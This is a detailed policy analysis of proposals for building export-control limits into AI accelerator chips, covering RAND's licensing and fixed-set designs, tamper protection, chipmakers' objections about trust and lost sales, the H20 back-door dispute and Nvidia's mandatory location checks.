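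The recommendation on testing is easier to carry out, and CNAS offered a more detailed version. It proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, followed by export licences with terms based on the chip's features and the risk at its destination. To encourage chipmakers to fund development, it wanted the Commerce Department to promise them future access to export markets if they built specified features. Such a promise would have removed much of the uncertainty in BIS's offer.

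### Other support for Question 2

RAND seems to be the only other policy group that published a comment welcoming Question 2, though the 41 comments on the rule may include further supporters. CNAS cited the question as a sign of official interest and urged chipmakers to start early, but it did so in a separate report, *Secure, Governable Chips*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the updated controls and praised the new system for deciding which chips need a licence, but its public summary does not mention limits built into hardware.

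## RAND's two designs: licensed chips and fixed sets

The most detailed technical answer to Question 2 is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), an 81-page RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues. It discusses two ways to limit what buyers can do with advanced American-designed chips. Under offline licensing, a chip needs regular permission to keep working at full speed. The fixed set allows fast communication only within a limited group of chips.

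The paper's subtitle repeats BIS's heading for Question 2, a heading the Future of Life Institute also quoted in its comment. It is unclear whether RAND also filed the paper as a comment. RAND published it on 18 January 2024, a day after the deadline, and its description of the paper does not mention a submission.

RAND covered the export-control aims such hardware could serve, the threats it might face and how it could be protected against them. Kulp was later joint lead author, with Aidan O'Gara and Will Hodgkins, of *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which develops both designs and lists the unsolved engineering problems.

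### How a licensed chip works

The licence in this design is a small digital file that the chip reads, separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. According to O'Gara and colleagues, RAND's scheme has three parts: the licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a throttling mechanism slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance.

Petrie worked out the details in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, three months after RAND's report. Petrie looked for the simplest version that a chipmaker could add through firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip. The licence contains the chip's identification number, a serial number for the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the licence with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which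 would last about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles per second, a typical rate for an H100.

The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware is not an old version without the licensing system.
2. It looks for a stored licence and checks the regulator's signature, the chip number and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
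3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

In Petrie's version, a chip without a valid licence does no computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe milder versions in which the chip keeps running, but slowly, or loses only one capability, such as fast transfers to memory.

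The chip does not need an internet connection for any of this. An owner who keeps a cluster off the internet for security reasons can send the regulator a list of chip numbers by email and load the licences by hand. But in Petrie's design, the owner loses the unused part of a licence whenever the chip loses power. To preserve it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

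Recording the serial numbers is difficult because an owner might be able to alter ordinary memory. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence covered 10¹⁵ cycles and used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 21 months. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but they would also let a chip run for longer after the regulator decided to cut it off.

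### Who issues licences and what they measure

Petrie wants a regulator to approve the licences, since fear of bad publicity might keep a chipmaker from refusing a customer. Chipmakers could still deliver approved licences through their existing servers. The system could also require signatures from several regulators, so that someone who stole one private key could not forge a licence. Ten days before RAND's paper appeared, CNAS proposed very similar "operating licenses" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, but its version would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew them.

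BIS would be the obvious regulator for chips exempted from its controls. It usually makes one decision about a sale, but here it would have to keep renewing permission for as long as the chips were in use. With licences of the size in Petrie's example, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 5.7 million a year. Software would have to issue nearly all of them automatically, and BIS would mainly decide whether to keep a customer on the approved list.

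The choice of meter determines which uses a licence can limit. O'Gara and colleagues adapted the following options from RAND's paper.

| What the chip counts | What the count reflects |
|---|---|
| Use of floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Use of integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and training data |
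| Data sent over links such as NVLink | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent over PCIe, the usual link to the CPU | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading training data |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the owner is using the hardware |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the design only has to turn chips on or off. Clock cycles do not show the regulator what the chip is computing. Measuring the data sent over NVLink would be closer to what BIS asked about in Question 2. A chip could work freely on its own but need a new licence after exchanging a certain amount of data with others. The regulator would need to set the allowance carefully, because eight chips in one server also exchange a great deal of data, as do chips that together run a large finished model.

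### Licences suit smuggling better than Question 2

A licence would do most to deter theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would stop working within days or weeks, and a smuggler would have to keep deceiving the regulator to get renewals. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop licensing them wherever they were. O'Gara and colleagues say licensing might be useful, for example, for exports to countries with a high risk of theft or re-export to China.

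An ordinary licence would not do what BIS asked for in Question 2, because it does not limit cluster size. A buyer with valid licences for 10,000 chips can connect all 10,000, and if BIS rationed licences by company, several companies could pool their chips. BIS would have to rely on its knowledge of each customer, as it already does when it reviews export applications. The main gain would be that BIS could change its decision after the sale.

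Even that power would work slowly, because the regulator has no remote switch and can only refuse the next licence. An owner with a stockpile of licences could keep using the chips for months. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a secure clock to the chip, so that each licence expires on a set date even if the owner has not used it.

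The basic idea is already in commercial use. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. Nvidia added restrictions on cryptocurrency mining to its gaming cards in 2021. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than that, because the chip would not have to recognise what its owner was computing. Petrie roughly estimated that developers would need three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. But a country under export controls would have much more to gain from breaking these restrictions than Intel's customers and Nvidia's gamers did.

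### Firmware now or a security module later

CNAS wanted chipmakers to put the licence check in a hardened security module, a separate protected circuit on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current licence. If someone discovered a flaw in the firmware, owners would have to install the corrected version to keep using their chips.

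Petrie's version relies on security features that chips already have. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 describes checks on the firmware's origin and protection against reinstalling older firmware. Petrie concluded from this that the H100 has the features the scheme needs most, but could not tell how much secure memory was left for recording licences.

A firmware update could also reach chips that customers already own, but those customers would have little reason to install software that lets a regulator disable their hardware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible. Otherwise, BIS could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would have little effect on smugglers, who do not seek BIS's permission and may have no valid warranty.

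The two proposals work as stages of one programme. CNAS suggested starting with firmware on chips already approved for export to places with a high risk of diversion, then adding stronger hardware in later generations. Petrie designed the licence file so that both versions could use the same format and approval process.

CNAS's final stage went much further than BIS's voluntary offer. It called for a White House order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with the goal of building these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. The government would not have to activate them immediately. CNAS argued that adding the hardware takes months at best and probably years, so a government that waited for an emergency would be too late. This is a good reason to start the engineering early, but a less convincing reason to install a dormant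 off switch in every chip, since buyers would have to trust the government to use it only as promised.

### Binding a fixed set together

A fixed set needs no renewals. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a manufacturer assembles AI chips into a "pod" and authorises each chip in advance to connect only to the others in the pod. A root of trust protects the connections. The chips also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

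Deciding where to enforce the limit is harder. Cluster-management software can detect how all the machines are connected, but the owner runs it and may be able to alter it easily. Chips, network cards and switches are harder to alter, but each has information about only part of the system. A server's CPU, for example, can identify its own network connections but not what lies beyond them. Data centres also combine equipment from different suppliers in different layouts, so a method that works on one cluster may not work on another.

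O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data a chip sends over its links. Only chips with the right key could read the data, so whoever distributed the keys could limit how many chips work together. The H100 already has dedicated circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need its own. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, because confidential computing across several accelerators would probably need them too. Without these circuits, chips could instead occasionally challenge one another to prove their identity, but this would probably be less secure.

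Encryption alone would not produce the limit in BIS's example, because customers still need a slower route out of the set to load data and retrieve results. Designers would have to add that route separately, with a meter that the owner cannot reset, unlike the performance counters on current chips.

How to replace a failed chip remains unsolved. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is any secure way to change the list of permitted chips, and note that failures in large clusters are common enough to matter. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a set of 256 would lose about one a month. The manufacturer could include spares from the start, but it would have to prevent the customer from using them as extra capacity. It could also sign an updated list whenever a chip failed, but it would need proof that the old chip was out of service, and the customer would again have a continuing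 relationship with an outside authority, which a fixed set was meant to avoid.

An adjustable cap, an alternative from O'Gara and colleagues, would make replacement easier. Each chip has a secure identity and may communicate with only a certain number of others. A regulator can raise or lower that number, which the chips check periodically. The cap could also change as BIS's view of dangerous models changed, whereas a fixed set would keep its original limit for life. But a secure mechanism for changing the limit would also give attackers a new target, and the paper leaves open whether such a cap would resist even moderately well-funded ones.

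*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another variant of RAND's fixed set, which moves the limit out of the chips and into special networking equipment. The equipment has a physical switch between a fast and a very slow setting, and inspectors could see which was in use. The paper's example of a slow setting is 1 megabit per second, 8,000 times slower than BIS's 1 GB/s. This could work under a treaty that gave inspectors regular access, but it would be a poor basis for exporting chips to a buyer who could replace the equipment with an ordinary network switch once the inspectors had left.

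Fixed sets match Question 2 more closely than licences do, because they would let BIS permit small clusters without monitoring each customer for years. However, they would do nothing about smuggling, since a complete set would work just as well after crossing a border, and BIS could not disable a set that turned up in a weapons laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken fixed sets more than licences. A chip could combine the two designs, but the manufacturer would have to build and protect both.

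### Protecting the hardware from its owner

Both designs have to work against the chip's owner, whereas most computer security protects an owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every relevant attacker, given their abilities and budget. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly but does not prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

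The protection a chip needs depends on who buys it. CNAS described three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a "minimally adversarial" context, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an "openly adversarial" context, they will spend very large sums and don't care if they are discovered.

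A large cloud company in an allied country probably belongs in the first group, because cheating would put its future supply of chips at risk. A reseller in a third country might belong in the second. BIS had to plan for the third group when it considered exempting chips for China, where American inspectors might have no access. Tamper-evident packaging, which CNAS considered a feasible next step, is useful only if someone inspects it.

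Petrie credits RAND with one protective measure that needs no special packaging. A chip can measure its use in several ways and compare the results, so an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. If the results disagree, the chip has to impose a real penalty, such as cancelling the rest of its licence. Petrie also follows RAND in giving priority to attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, because a developer who needs 10,000 accelerators gains little from unlocking one.

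Stronger protection would cover the whole enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues describe a fine electrical mesh that detects any opening, and radio waves whose pattern changes when someone disturbs the interior. The chip could also derive its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure would destroy the key. If the system detected an intrusion, it could erase the key the chip needs to start, blow internal fuses or ignite a thin reactive layer that destroys the silicon.

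Several of these techniques exist in other products, but engineers have not tested them extensively on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat without giving attackers access. Technicians also need to reach failed parts. False alarms would be a serious nuisance in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 chips had one every ten years, the operator would face almost three a day. Electronic sensors need power, so a chip may need a battery to protect it during shipping and storage.

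Researchers have found weaknesses in existing secure hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues report that some physical attacks are becoming easier as the equipment gets cheaper. Like CNAS, they conclude that chipmakers did not design the physical security of existing features, such as secure enclaves, for untrusted operators whom nobody inspects.

Later work has improved the designs more than the evidence that they would be secure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure as the first of four projects for future work, although tamper evidence is a lower standard than the tamperproof root of trust BIS had suggested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes licensing as ready for use as a legal reporting system but finds that hardware-enforced licensing still requires research and development. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years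 was therefore too optimistic at the shorter end. The longer end runs until January 2028 and assumes a level of effort that chipmakers may never have begun.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security circuits spread throughout the chip, to avoid relying on a single protected module. Each circuit blocks essential logic unless it has recently received authorisation. It generates a fresh random number, and the authoriser uses a key to issue a licence valid for that number. The authorisation has to lapse by itself because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. An attacker would presumably have to defeat many circuits instead of one. However, chipmakers would need to design the circuits into new silicon, so the scheme lacks the speed of deployment that made Petrie's version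 attractive.

Licensing is more likely than a fixed set to remain useful if the protection on some chips fails. Evading it requires defeating the protection on every chip, whereas O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge separate sets. A licence that is hard but not impossible to break could therefore still be worthwhile for chips going to a third country, especially with inspections.

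O'Gara and colleagues suggest one reason why protection need not last forever. AI accelerators last around three years, or customers replace them after about two when a new generation arrives, and each generation can correct the flaws of the last. This helps less with buyers under export controls, who have good reason to keep their old chips running and keep looking for a way to unlock them if they cannot get newer ones.

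## The industry's case against: cost, trust and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members bring in more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, warned BIS against the idea. It filed a 21-page comment on the day of the deadline, with three sentences on Question 2. It argued that the harm to chipmakers would go well beyond the cost of designing and building the limits, because foreign customers would avoid American chips over worries about their privacy or US government surveillance. The association also thought it "highly unlikely" that such mechanisms could track semiconductors, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

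### How a limit could drive buyers away

The association did not develop its argument about trust, but the argument is strong. Customers cannot inspect the billions of transistors in an accelerator, so they have to take the manufacturer's word that a circuit for counting data does nothing else. An American manufacturer also has to obey American law. If another supplier's chip is nearly as good, suspicion of spying is enough to make a bank or a foreign ministry buy it instead.

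Customers outside China could share this suspicion. Chipmakers save money by using one silicon design for several products and disabling parts of it in some of them. If Nvidia had added a network limit to its main design to sell to China, a customer in Germany would have received chips with the same circuits switched off. A separate design for China would have avoided this, but Nvidia would have had to recover the design's whole cost from sales in a market that BIS could close again.

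Customers who switch to another supplier may not come back. Elsewhere in its comment, the association points out that manufacturers build chips tightly into their products, which makes adding a second supplier difficult, expensive and rare. A customer changing AI accelerators would also have to adapt its software.

According to the association, overseas customers accounted for more than 80 per cent of US chip sales, and China alone for 35 per cent in 2022, which leaves at least 45 per cent for other foreign markets. Losing 1 per cent of sales in those other markets would therefore cancel a gain of about 1.3 per cent in China. However, these figures cover all chips, and the split for accelerators may be quite different. The association also did not estimate how many customers would leave, so readers cannot judge the size of the loss from its comment.

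### Designing out American parts

The association called this loss "yet another chilling effect" because it had already spent several pages on the effects of existing controls. It argued that foreign manufacturers increasingly avoid American parts for fear of "tainting" their own products. A product made abroad can fall under US export rules because it contains American chips or technology, and its maker may then need US government permission to sell it. The association said that even companies the rules did not cover were choosing other suppliers, because they could not fully understand the current rules or predict the next ones.

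It mentioned the satellite industry as a possible precedent. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite exports in 1999, a European manufacturer began advertising satellites without American parts.

Most of the evidence in the comment suggests that Chinese companies were replacing goods they could no longer rely on buying from abroad. For example, Chinese chip factories awarded 47 per cent of their equipment tenders to local manufacturers between January and August 2023, and Huawei had released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Neither example shows a customer rejecting an American product because of a feature inside it.

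A survey by another trade group is just as hard to apply. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which dates from January 2024 despite the year printed on it, reports that 51 per cent of members had lost sales because trade tensions made customers uncertain about future supply. The council acknowledged export controls were only part of the cause. Some technology companies had lost customers who expected controls that never came. This is good evidence that rumours of controls can reduce sales, and a public debate about limits in chips could easily start such rumours. But these customers feared losing their supply, which a lasting exemption would have made more secure.

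One of the association's own arguments favours an exemption. It wrote that a foreign competitor has little commercial reason to invest in catching up when controls cover only the most advanced products, but that extending them to less advanced products gives the competitor a much larger home market and can justify more investment. By the same reasoning, selling network-limited accelerators in China would take customers away from Huawei and leave it with less money to improve its chips, which the association did not consider. Such sales would have this effect only if Chinese buyers preferred a fast American chip with a limit to a slower Chinese one without.

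### A trillion semiconductors and a few million accelerators

The association's remark about tracking does not address BIS's question, because the chips in BIS's example would not send information to anyone. The exemption would also apply only to the chips in 3A090 and the computers in 4A090. By outside estimates, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre accelerators in 2023, or about four for every million semiconductors sold worldwide. Most of the rest were simple parts, such as power controllers and sensors, that nobody could use to train a large model.

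The association was probably responding to a wider debate, since it called BIS's idea "on-chip governance", a phrase that also covers offline licensing and the monitoring schemes in the Future of Life Institute's comment. A regulator who renews a chip's licence every week learns at least that the chip is still in use. BIS had also invited methods other than its own example, so customers could reasonably wonder whether a simple limit would later become a way to monitor them.

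Buyers can distrust a chip even if it reports nothing, so the argument about trust does not depend on tracking. The argument was weaker in China than the association implied, and the larger risk was in other countries. The controls already kept the fastest accelerators out of China, so a chipmaker whose limited version failed there would lose its development costs but few existing sales.

The association also did not mention that the limit would be optional. A company that expected it to scare off customers could leave it out. The best reply to this is in another part of the same comment, where the association complains that uneven licensing creates winners and losers, and asks BIS to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products. If BIS had exempted one company's chip, that company might have had the Chinese market for fast accelerators to itself for a year or more. Its rivals would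 have been under pressure to add the limit too, whatever they thought about trust.

An optional feature can also become mandatory. A chipmaker that proved a limit was practical would have made it harder to resist calls from the Future of Life Institute and CNAS to require such hardware.

### No figures on cost, time or demand

The association gave none of the figures BIS had requested. It predicted that the harm would exceed the cost of design but estimated neither. A trade association has difficulty supplying such figures because its members compete and do not want to show one another their costs and product plans.

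No chipmaker seems to have published a cost estimate for a network limit since then. The public estimates still come from outsiders, and neither CNAS nor Petrie estimated the cost of the fixed set that BIS had described.

Rising chip performance could shorten the time such a product stays useful. Commenting on another BIS rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported that the total processing performance (TPP) of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years, and that those members expected it to double or triple again in future products. A set of 256 chips, each four times as fast as an H100, could finish a training run of GPT-4's size in about a year and a half, compared with six years for 256 H100s. BIS might therefore reduce the permitted size of a set before a company that had spent four years developing a limited chip could start selling it.

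In the same comment, the association criticised the newer rule for restricting chips regardless of their use or cluster size. The US government had offered in Question 2 to take cluster size into account, and the association had responded with a warning.

It preferred changes to the written rules. In reply to Question 5, it suggested discussing detailed technical limits in forums such as one of BIS's advisory committees. It also wanted BIS to exclude mass-market chips, which shops sell from stock to anyone and buyers can install without much help. This might have exempted a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, but not a server full of H100s. Finally, it asked BIS to open the notification procedure to data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 whose high performance density made them ineligible.

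Chipmakers' experience with the notification procedure also gave them reason to doubt BIS's offer. BIS calls the procedure a licence exception, but the association considered it a new licence requirement in practice, and the US-China Business Council called it a "slimmed-down license". The association said that when BIS issued the rule, officials had not settled how they would review notifications. To exempt a limited chip, they would have had to decide whether its security could withstand a foreign government, which is a much harder question.

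In December, Thornton, an official at the association, said the industry was still "struggling to understand" the existing rules (Export Compliance Daily, *Export Control Uncertainty Is at All-Time High, Chip Industry Official Says*, 2023). Thornton wanted clear rules that did not leave companies to work out the spirit of the law. Question 2 still left them to do that, because BIS had not defined the capabilities that worried it.

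However, hardware limits do not seem to have been a pressing concern for the industry. When the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) wrote to BIS again in April, it listed nine points in the advanced-computing rule that the agency still needed to address. They ranged from the meaning of "datacenter" to the treatment of customer-support staff, and none concerned Question 2.

### Other trade groups and individual companies

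Three other trade groups commented on the rule without answering Question 2. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Cisco, wrote mainly about cloud computing and foreign employees. BSA (2023) accepted that further controls might be justified when military users or companies on a US blacklist rented advanced chips for military purposes. It opposed banning remote access for whole countries because it thought a ban would send customers to Chinese cloud companies and could speed up China's development of its own AI chips.

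The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), which has more than 400 members, answered Questions 1, 4, 5 and 6. It told BIS that cloud companies generally do not know what models their customers are developing, because customers encrypt their data and usually regard their training methods as trade secrets. The association expected that if BIS made cloud companies report such details, they would have little to report and would lose customers to foreign competitors.

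This is the chipmakers' argument about trust applied to a service, but it also points to an advantage of a network limit. A fixed set of chips restricts training without anyone having to know what the customer is training. The cloud companies might still have disliked the limit because they rent the same accelerators for both small and large jobs, which they could not do freely with chips locked into groups of 256. American cloud companies could have avoided the problem by buying chips without the limit.

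The Software & Information Industry Association explained that resellers often cannot tell whether a manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres. It proposed separate entries on the control list, so that manufacturers could give resellers this information through a classification number. A separate entry could also help resellers tell chips exempted for their technical limits from ordinary ones.

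The US-China Business Council was concerned about repairs to products such as games consoles. Chinese law requires manufacturers to supply replacement parts for up to two years, so the council wanted an exception for parts containing controlled chips. In return, BIS could require customers to return the defective part for destruction. If the same requirement applied to a fixed set, a manufacturer could confirm that a failed chip was out of service before authorising a replacement. The requirement would not help if the customer claimed the old chip had been lost.

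Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and the large cloud companies do not seem to have published their own answers to Question 2, though any of them may have answered the Bureau of Industry and Security, perhaps in confidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association represented almost the whole industry, but few of its members make AI accelerators. Most had nothing to gain from an exemption and could lose sales if foreign buyers came to distrust American chips in general. That may explain why the association's answer was so negative, and it makes the answer a poor guide to how Nvidia would have responded to a firm offer of an exemption.

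### The H20 and the fear of back doors

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025 was the first serious test of the argument about trust. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese data centres, keeping its performance below the October 2023 thresholds. The US government restricted it anyway, then relented. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

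The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said it had information about the alleged back door and demanded documents. Nvidia denied that the back door existed. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* says the suspected feature could shut the chip down remotely.

The episode supports the association's prediction that buyers would fear American control. A government that distrusts a chip can also stop its companies from buying it, even if they want it. But the episode weakens the association's case in one respect. If Nvidia's denial is true, the suspicion arose without any such feature, so leaving limits out of a chip does not protect its maker. American politicians had been discussing tracking and remote controls in public for months, which may have been enough to cause the suspicion.

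The regulator's motives are also uncertain. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and accusing Nvidia serves that aim whether or not officials believe the accusation. The behaviour of private customers in countries without a competing chip industry would be a better test, but no evidence of that kind has appeared.

### Nvidia's objection to controls that owners cannot switch off

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He rejected back doors as well as kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and objected to proposals for built-in controls that could do this without the user's knowledge and consent. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the post seemed aimed at American lawmakers as much as at China, because a bill, the Chip Security Act, would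 require manufacturers to add tracking technology.

BIS's fixed set is a different kind of control because it needs no remote switch and the manufacturer would tell every customer about the limit before the sale. The post therefore does not directly answer Question 2, although part of its reasoning applies. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the distinction Nvidia drew between hardware controls and optional software, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Users can turn the software off and its maker can repair flaws found later, but neither is possible with a control fixed in the hardware.

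The two sides disagree most sharply over whether owners should be able to switch such features off. Nvidia wants customers to trust its chips because they have this control, but a limit that the owner can switch off would be worthless to BIS. A designer could meet the objection about repairs by putting part of the limit in firmware, but a regulator would then have to trust the manufacturer not to relax it in an update. Nvidia has not always given owners this control. It did not intend the owners of its gaming cards to be able to remove the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining.

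Reber compared hardware controls to the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. Manufacturers could leave the chip out, and hardly anyone outside the government bought telephones that contained it. The comparison is a fair warning about voluntary schemes, but telephone buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Chinese companies could not legally buy an unrestricted H100, so a limited one might still have been the best chip they could get.

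### Location checks become compulsory

Nvidia later moved some way towards the monitoring that its trade association had said would drive customers away. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) notes that the data could indicate which country a chip is in.

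The industry continued to question whether a legal requirement would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that they could of course do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, so his account would be weak evidence by itself.

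Nvidia's own decision is much stronger evidence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new requirement for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Those based outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence and prove where their Nvidia data-centre chips are. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check in person, according to Udinmwen's (2026) *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

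Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool largely answers the objection that nobody could track the chips. Nvidia needs to track only the accelerators that particular customers operate, not a trillion semiconductors, and it went from announcing the tool to requiring it in about a year. But the tool checks where chips are and does not prevent anyone from combining them, so BIS can infer little from that year about how long a network limit would take to develop.

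The decision also suggests that Nvidia does not expect to lose many customers abroad over monitoring, or that it fears new legislation more. Neoclouds have few good alternatives to its chips, and they may accept conditions they would refuse from a weaker supplier. The requirement is only days old, too recent for any effect on sales to show. If customers start moving to other suppliers, that will be the first direct evidence for the association's prediction.

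Nvidia's distinction between fixed hardware and optional software has become less convincing. A neocloud can still refuse the software, but it would then presumably have trouble buying more chips. Its position is similar to that of a customer whose chip needs a new licence every month.

### Who would have bought a limited chip

The best evidence that Chinese buyers will pay for weakened accelerators is the H20, a chip that Nvidia deliberately made slower. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, made before the United States began to require licences for the chip.

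But the H20 is almost the opposite of what BIS described. Its TPP is about 2,370, or 15 per cent of the H100's, but its NVLink connections are as fast as the H100's and nothing in the chip restricts the size of a cluster, so a customer who needs more computing power can add more H20s. A chip built to answer Question 2 would run at full speed but could not be joined into large clusters. The H20's sales are therefore little evidence that companies training very large models would buy such a chip. They are better evidence of demand for inference, since many customers used the H20 for that and a network limit would barely affect it.

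Nvidia also had an incentive to choose the H20's design, because it could check the chip against published thresholds itself, without first persuading BIS that a new security mechanism would work. Even so, the US government later restricted the chip. A company deciding whether to work for years on a network limit would have had to expect at least as much trouble, and its product would have been harder to sell elsewhere.

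The incentive weakened further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips with case-by-case review for China and Macau. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. A Chinese company that can get one has little reason to buy a chip tied to a fixed group, unless the limited chip is much cheaper or easier to obtain. The policy also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a limited chip designed now would not qualify.

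## Think tanks that answered other questions: inspections, registries and cloud access

Some of the specialists best placed to judge Question 2 wrote to BIS about other parts of the rule. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) covers chip smuggling, the strategy behind the controls and the definition of a data-centre chip in Question 5. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) answered only Question 1, on cloud computing. Their comments are still relevant to Question 2 because they discuss what a buyer could do with a few hundred chips and where else a Chinese company could find thousands.

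The comment on CNAS's website gives its authors' views, not the think tank's. It cites a paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald as its authors' earlier work, so those two probably wrote it. The comment left out Question 2, but this did not mean that they opposed hardware limits. Fist also co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, the report in favour of on-chip mechanisms that CNAS (2024) had released on 8 January. CSET took no position on such limits.

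### Military models that need few chips

The CNAS comment pointed out that models for the military and surveillance uses BIS wanted to prevent vary widely in how much hardware they need. Training a cutting-edge general-purpose model at a reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, which made enforcement relatively manageable. But the best specialised models for writing code, predicting protein sequences, classifying images or steering robots needed only tens to hundreds. The comment predicted that such models would become more relevant to the uses that worried BIS, and that it would be very difficult to keep so few chips out of China.

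They did not apply this to Question 2, but it fairly clearly implies that one exempted set of 256 accelerators could train many of the specialised models at full speed. A model that normally took 500 chips one month to train would take the set about two months. The limit would mainly hold back very large general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security intended to allow small- and medium-scale training, but it did not discuss how many of the military uses it wanted to prevent might need only training on that scale.

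The existing ban does not stop small models either. According to the CNAS comment, developers can train specialised models fairly cheaply on chips outside the controls, such as gaming cards. A military laboratory that got 256 H100s instead of a room full of gaming cards would save time and money but might not gain any new ability. The exemption would matter more if many laboratories bought sets, which they could do openly instead of competing for smuggled chips. BIS could have reduced the maximum to 32 chips, but that would still have been enough to train the smallest of these models and would have made the product much less useful to commercial customers.

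On Question 5, the response describes the problem of telling data-centre and consumer chips apart as "to some extent intractable". A strict definition would restrict cards that only gamers want, while a loose one would allow exports of hardware that laboratories can use. A built-in limit would spare BIS some of this sorting, because a chip that cannot join a large cluster is of little use for a very large training run, whether it is sold for gaming or for data centres.

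### A registry and random inspections

To deal with smuggling, the authors wanted BIS to keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the earlier paper by Fist and Grunewald, explains how this would work. Owners would report every chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip numbers at random and require the owners to present those chips at short notice.

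To save money, owners could post the chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's number, look for signs of tampering and use the package receipts to confirm where it came from. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China before posting it. If a chip failed to arrive, BIS could investigate the owner or temporarily block further purchases.

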